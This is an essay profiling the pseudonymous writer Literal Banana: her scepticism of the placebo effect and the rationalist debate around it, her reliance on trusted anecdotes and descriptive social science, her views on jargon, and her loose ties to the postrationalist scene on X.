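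### The case for a real effect

Greenberg's most persuasive example was stage fright. Nervous speakers are partly afraid of becoming too nervous to speak, so a pill they trust could calm them even if it contained nothing. Literal Banana agreed that this was possible. She compared it to putting a plaster on a small child's knee, which reassures the child that the injury isn't serious, and said that it was more about seeking information than a placebo effect. But an improvement caused by an inert pill is a placebo effect on the ordinary definition, so here she seems to be disputing the name more than the effect.

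They discussed the nocebo effect, the placebo effect's harmful counterpart, in much the same way. Someone who wrongly believes they've swallowed poison might well start to feel ill. She accepts that strong emotions change the body but doubts that an inert pill or injection is comparable to a situation that would produce them. The direct evidence in the Cochrane review is thin. In the largest of three trials that studied harm, with 1,066 patients, nausea was 36 percent more common with a placebo, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 5 percent less to 95 percent more.

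The evidence for a placebo effect is better for particular conditions and treatments. *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* found a modest but fairly consistent effect on nausea. *Placebo effects in low back pain*, a 2021 review that compared placebos with no treatment, found significant effects for sham acupuncture and sham spinal manipulation. Both are elaborate procedures in which a practitioner touches the patient, so they might provide more relief than a pill, or make patients feel more obliged to report relief.

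Literal Banana doubts that brain scans get round the problem of self-reports. When people feel painful heat, cold or pressure, a recognisable pattern of activity appears in the brain, and she says that placebos don't change it. They do change a second pattern, which reflects parts of the pain response that don't depend on the strength of the stimulus. She suspects that people can alter this second pattern at will, perhaps to be polite. One of the researchers behind the scans objected that she had misread them, and that they do show something separate from response bias. She kept her view but admitted that she doesn't know much about that brain network. Even if people can produce the signal deliberately, that doesn't show that they did so in the studies.

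Another argument that placebos relieve pain comes from experiments with drugs that block opioids. A 1978 experiment found that one such drug prevented placebo pain relief, which would be surprising if participants had reported relief only to be polite. In her essay, Literal Banana answers that most of the positive results come from one group of related laboratories, and that other laboratories have found conflicting results.

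Animals ought to be the best test, since a rat has no reason to please a researcher. Literal Banana's favourite source is Swanton's master's thesis, *Learned analgesic cue association and placebo analgesia in rats* (2020). As she described it to Greenberg, Swanton tried three times to teach rats to associate particular surroundings with less pain, using more animals than most earlier researchers, and never got the effect. Swanton's combined analysis of earlier studies did find an effect, but the few she rated as higher quality did not. Boorman, Crawford and colleagues write in *Direct comparisons of neural activity during placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia* (2025) that it "remains unclear" whether animals experience these effects at all.

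The most recent dispute is about whether perceived time affects wound healing. In 2023 Peter Aungle and Ellen Langer reported that minor wounds healed faster when people thought more time had passed. Each volunteer went through three 28-minute conditions, in which time seemed to run at half, normal or double speed. Andrew Gelman and Nicholas Brown argued in 2024 that Aungle and Langer had made statistical errors and misread earlier research. In their 2026 reply, *Beyond Statistical Myopia*, Aungle, Chen and Holmes reran the analysis with the model the critics had recommended and still found the main effect. They also accused Gelman and Brown of ignoring decades of well-replicated placebo research.

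Brown and Gelman replied with a paper whose title calls for external replication, saying they were still sceptical. In *Mind-body healing* (2026), a post on his blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Gelman writes that he sees no evidence that changing people's sense of time helps them heal. The new analysis answers one statistical objection, but no reanalysis can show that the result would appear again in different people. If other laboratories reproduced the finding, it would undermine Literal Banana's view that belief doesn't heal wounds. It wouldn't show that sugar pills heal them, because nobody in the experiment took a placebo.

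By the end of the podcast she and Greenberg agreed that any average effect was small. He still thought that believing in a treatment probably makes some experiences more pleasant, especially where anxiety is involved. She bet that there was "zero healing effect" and that response bias accounted for the rest.

### Rationalists on the same evidence

Some rationalists had become sceptical of the placebo effect independently of her. Nine years before the podcast, Moore (2016) covered the Cochrane review on Greenberg's site and reported that observers who physically evaluated patients found virtually no effect. Scott Alexander attributed most of the supposed effect to regression to the mean in *Powerless Placebos*, published on Slate Star Codex on 31 January 2018.

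Alexander makes an exception for experiences such as pain. He draws on the book *Surfing Uncertainty*, which argues that the brain constantly guesses what it is about to perceive and uses the senses to correct the guess. Vision provides so much information that bad guesses don't last. Pain signals are much noisier, so someone who expects relief may really feel some. He also describes a patient, shaking with anxiety, who told him she felt completely better the moment she swallowed a pill, long before she could have absorbed it. She could have said this out of politeness, and Alexander doesn't say whether she also stopped shaking, which would have been harder to explain that way.

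The LessWrong post *Why I don’t believe in the placebo effect* appeared in 2024, no later than 4 November. Its author had considered the effect a well-known scientific fact before reading the same review. The post refers to Alexander's post but not to Literal Banana, whose essay was out by 20 November. Alexander wrote too early to cite either. In the podcast, Literal Banana traced her scepticism to Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, and said she had found the main objections by arguing on Twitter for a month. These writers may have reached similar conclusions separately, but they all relied on the same collection of trials, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from those trials.

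The LessWrong author also corrects Alexander, who had been surprised that the review found an effect for nausea but not for depression. The estimate was 0.25 for both, but the depression result was less certain, with a confidence interval that included zero. The author then compares the depression estimate with an analysis in which antidepressants beat placebos by 0.49, and concludes that the drugs' benefits aren't mostly a placebo effect.

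The post then traces a claim that people who took a placebo could have twice the immune response of people who took nothing. The claim had reached the rationalists through Robin Hanson, who had picked it up from *New Scientist*. The author looked up the original trial, which was about echinacea and the common cold, and found no significant difference in the immune measurements. However, people in the trial who already believed in echinacea said their colds ended about two days sooner if they got a pill of any kind. A rationalist blogger had passed on the mistake, and a LessWrong user caught it by much the same kind of checking that Literal Banana does.

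The best objection in the comments came from a user called kromem, who argued that an overall average is misleading when some placebos take 16 points off a pain scale and others take off 3. The author had seen no difference between placebo pills and no pill in about four depression studies, but conceded that the effect might come from other kinds of studies. The review supports both of them. Physical placebos such as sham acupuncture had an average effect of 0.31, while pills and other pharmacological placebos had an average effect of 0.10, which would be two to three points on a 100-point pain scale.

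## Anecdotes, jargon and her place among the postrationalists

Literal Banana's main alternative to studies is listening to people. She told The Browser that she had drifted away from citing research on important questions and towards her own experience. With rare exceptions, she said, stories from yourself and people you trust are "almost the only kind of evidence that's real". She knows this sounds low-status to anyone who has learned that anecdotes aren't evidence. She was already joking about this shift in "Ignorance, a skilled practice", which had appeared by 2 February 2020. The essay opens with a mock safety notice assuring readers that they won't start reaching for personal anecdotes, or gradually stop expecting knowledge to exist on every new question they think of.

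### Stories from people she trusts

She said on Clearer Thinking in 2022 that the worth of an anecdote depends on who tells it. The teller needs honesty, a good memory and some sensitivity, and may deserve trust about computer science but not about aesthetics. A story about a friend of a friend may still be worth telling, but it carries less information because nobody knows exactly who it happened to or what else was going on.

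Greenberg objected that basically every anecdote has an opposite. Literal Banana replied that this is how you know they're real. The anthropologist Donald Brown listed traits he believed every human society shares, including proverbs that contradict each other. People keep both "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" because each is right in some situations. She thinks anecdotes work the same way, so two contradictory ones can both be true, and you can learn more from the pair than from either moral.

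That is a good answer to whether something can happen, but a poor one to how often it happens or what caused it. Suppose 1,000 people try a worthless remedy for a complaint that clears up within a week in 30 percent of cases. About 300 of them will have a true story about taking the remedy and getting better. They may all be honest and observant, so knowing whom to trust doesn't help you tell whether the remedy works.

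Literal Banana reasons this way herself about medicine. In the same interview, she described the excitement over a woman who had been free of depression for a year after electrical brain stimulation. She wasn't persuaded, because earlier brain implants had also looked great until researchers ran randomised trials. When Greenberg mentioned in 2025 that people swear by homeopathic remedies, she guessed that they had happened to be taking one when a bad spell ended. In practice, she relies on anecdotes for what an experience was like and on controlled trials, presumably among her rare exceptions, for what a treatment did.

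### Coffee tasters and stamp collecting

She does admire one small branch of social science, ethnomethodology, which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded. It is the study of how people make sense of what they do together. As she describes it, researchers embed themselves in a group and try to work out its methods. They take their abstractions from the people they study instead of bringing their own, and they accept that their account will never be complete.

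One of the best examples, she says, is a study of professional coffee tasters. Liberman (2012), in *The phenomenology of coffee tasting*, starts from the industry's need to identify flavours objectively so that people can buy and sell coffee competently around the world. But each taster can only go by what he or she tastes. If one of them calls a coffee "woody", the others may all think they know what that means, but they still have to talk until they agree on what it refers to in that particular cup. Even with the trade's standard wheel of 108 flavours, somebody has to decide whether the coffee has a given flavour. Literal Banana likes that the research follows the tasters' actual conversations, down to the intonation. Liberman's later book, *Tasting Coffee* (2022), draws on the work of tasters in more than a dozen countries.

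A researcher using a questionnaire would ask each taster to rate woodiness from one to seven and then average the answers, leaving out the conversation in which the tasters settled what they were rating. Still, coffee is a favourable case for her, because the tasters can all sip from the same cup and have a commercial reason to agree. People trying to compare how happy they are can't directly experience each other's happiness.

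When Greenberg asked Literal Banana what single change she would make to social science, she said she would move it away from theory and towards "collecting postage stamps", a dismissive description of biology before Darwin. Naturalists spent a long time collecting particular specimens before evolution could "pop out" of them. Social scientists, she thinks, started with attractive theories and never did the collecting. She would rather they studied traffic than compassion. She might interview everyone in her town over the age of ninety about what life was like when they were young. She also thinks people who post their whole lives online already do some of this work.

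Greenberg asked whether much of the value of science lies in being able to generalise. She said that would be great, but nobody is close to it yet. He didn't find her vision very inspiring, because it lowers the ambition of social science to describing things and collecting details. He would rather choose something people care about, such as forming a new habit, build a tool for it and see whether the tool works. She had no problem with that, and even suggested that trying to have an effect may be a measure of how real something is.

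The comparison with Darwin shows that collecting can come before a good theory, but not that a theory will follow, and Literal Banana admitted that social science may not even be moving toward one. A naturalist with a new question can also go back to a beetle in a drawer and measure it again, while an interview preserves only what somebody thought to ask and write down. She acknowledged that a few pages can't hold everything that mattered in a person's life, and that how useful they are depends on how well somebody writes them.

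### Words that point at things

Her taste for particulars also explains which jargon she likes. She spins yarn as a hobby, which has many old words. Spinners comb wool onto a hackle (a spiky comb) and pull it off through the hole in a diz (a small, button-like object) to make roving, which is wool prepared for spinning. Greenberg said it sounded as if she were making it up, but anyone who doubts that a diz exists can ask to see one. Other terms describe properties, such as a yarn's twist, and help beginners notice them. She thinks religious jargon may similarly pick out experiences that believers share, though she finds that case more abstract.

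She objects when an everyday abstract word takes on a technical meaning without notice, as when "trust" comes to mean contributions to a shared pot. She doesn't mind people arguing online over whether a public figure is a narcissist, because they are working through examples and can disagree about them.

Her own example from psychiatry shows that pointing doesn't solve everything. Psychology students who know only the wording of a diagnosis tend to see it in all their friends. Once they work with psychiatric patients, they learn how extreme bipolar disorder is, and the word now refers to something they have seen. But each doctor learns from different patients, so she suspects that each ends up with a slightly different idea of the condition.

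She doesn't assess the rationalists' vocabulary in these interviews, so applying her test to it is an inference. "Steelmanning" does fairly well. Nobody mistakes it for an ordinary word, so it can't shift between two meanings as easily as "trust" can. People can also point to an instance of it by comparing the original argument with the improved one and asking the person who made the original whether the new version is still theirs. The weak spot is the word "strongest", because an atheist's strongest version of a religious argument may be one that no believer would recognise.

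The meaning of "steelmanning" has also drifted, and Literal Banana has contributed to the change. In her "instant steelmanning", readers excuse a study's methods, with no opponent and hardly any argument. Greenberg pointed out that the meanings of craft terms also drift when a tool gradually changes shape, but that this causes little confusion because everyone can look at the tool.

"Pica" is a worse piece of jargon. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, told The New Atlantis that rationalists used the word for a pull towards spiritual things. In medicine it means a compulsion to eat dirt or other things that aren't food, often because of a nutritional deficiency. A rationalist could certainly point to a friend who had taken up Tarot, but calling that interest pica also implies that the friend is really hungry for something else, a claim that somebody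 would have to check.

### Light from the fingertips

Literal Banana takes inner experience as seriously as the postrationalists do. On Clearer Thinking in 2025, she said that mental states may be the most important things there are, whatever effect they have on the body. She once strongly felt a distinct mental state while in the crowd at a hypnosis session. She complained that scientists who study unusual states want to put a psychic on an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. She would rather someone read many interviews and look for common themes. She admitted that this sounds "more wishy-washy", but thinks it loses less information.

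She is much less accepting of hidden powers. She defends yoga teachers who ask people to imagine light coming out of their fingertips, because the image helps people find the right position and sense what their bodies are doing. But she says it gets silly when people take it "seriously as metaphysics". Greenberg, an amateur martial artist, said that a really good punch feels like energy travelling up from the floor and out through the arm, and that he could see why someone would call it chi. She was happy for him to use the idea because he could do so without believing in chi.

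One of her models is James Randi, a stage magician who spent years exposing claims of psychic powers. He taught people conjuring tricks and sent them undercover to parapsychologists, who were fooled. She wants psychologists to face the same suspicion. She uses "woo" for believers in ESP, but also for the placebo effect and the idea that subtle cues control people, both of which many laboratory researchers have supported.

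Some postrationalists draw a similar line between a practice and a belief. The New Atlantis mentions Rebecca Fox, a self-described radical agnostic who designs rituals and calls them "psychospiritual technology". Literal Banana would probably object more to Leverage Research, a think tank that hired many rationalists and effective altruists. It studied how energy healers and others might subtly influence people's mindsets through nonverbal cues, an idea close to the automaticity she attacks.

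Some rationalists dismiss postrationalism as organised self-deception, partly in reaction to a philosophical argument. Some postrationalists say that nobody can prove which test of truth is right, so people have to choose their test, and to some extent their beliefs, by what is useful for a purpose. Their critics answer that you can't know what is useful without already knowing a good deal about what is true.

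This charge mostly doesn't apply to Literal Banana, who keeps the useful image of light without the belief. She comes closest to it on homeopathy. She thinks that feeling in control of an illness that comes and goes is "probably healthy", even if the remedy does nothing, and that people who feel helped shouldn't care "what any banana thinks". But she tolerates such beliefs in other people and finds them hard to form herself.

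Rationalists would have a stronger case against her use of anecdotes. People misremember and see what they hope to see, and they can make the same mistakes when deciding whom to trust. She also told The Browser that her doubts about measuring abstractions are "almost more of an aesthetic orientation" than a conclusion she reached by logic. That is candid, but it gives someone with different tastes little reason to share her doubts.

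An anonymous essay, *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), complains instead that postrationalists deliberately obscure their ideas, making them nearly impossible to describe. The mock safety notice on "Ignorance, a skilled practice" could be cited as evidence. The complaint doesn't fit her essay on placebos, which makes definite claims about trials and effect sizes that other people can check and dispute.

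### Her standing on X and beyond it

Literal Banana doesn't call herself a postrationalist in any of her three interviews, and neither Greenberg nor Bram calls her one. Know Your Meme's list of prominent people in tpot omits her, but it has only three names, so this proves little. The site also describes a joke that eigenrobot, a well-known tpot account, pinned to its profile. In it, a nerd says that studies show he is right, and eigenrobot replies that it has never read a book and bases its whole worldview on gnosis, or mystical knowledge. Literal Banana also distrusts people who say "studies show", but she has usually read the studies.

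The case for placing her in tpot is circumstantial. She writes under a playful pseudonym on the same platform and shares many of the scene's interests. Her reading also overlaps with the rationalists'. In 2025 she recommended an essay on crying by Kevin Simler, who wrote a book with Robin Hanson. It seems fair to call her a neighbour of the postrationalists, but this evidence doesn't show that she or they consider her a member.

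She uses X partly to collect the sort of material she wishes social scientists would collect. She once asked people how they would judge whether they were happy without using a survey. She most enjoys it when someone describes an odd, specific experience and many others recognise it, although they had never thought of it that way. Unlike a survey researcher, she can ask people what they meant. But many of them must be strangers whose memory and honesty she can't judge, so their replies often fall short of her own standard for anecdotes. The replies also come only from people who see the question and feel like answering, so they can reveal experiences she hadn't imagined but can't show how common those are. She says she only wants an idea of the variety.

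She also finds opponents on X. When she argued about placebos there, people asked her about animal studies, brain imaging and the body's own opioids, and she learned from this that her essay needed to cover all three. In January 2025 she said that she hadn't had to change much since then, and that she hadn't tried to.

Much of the documented response to her work comes from outside tpot. Greenberg has interviewed her twice, Scott Alexander answered one of her essays at length, and Healthcare Economist recommended another as "interesting". A brain-imaging researcher told her she had misread the evidence. When Greenberg asked how people had reacted to the placebo essay, she said some had changed their minds, while others had told her it was a really good article but they still believed in the placebo effect.
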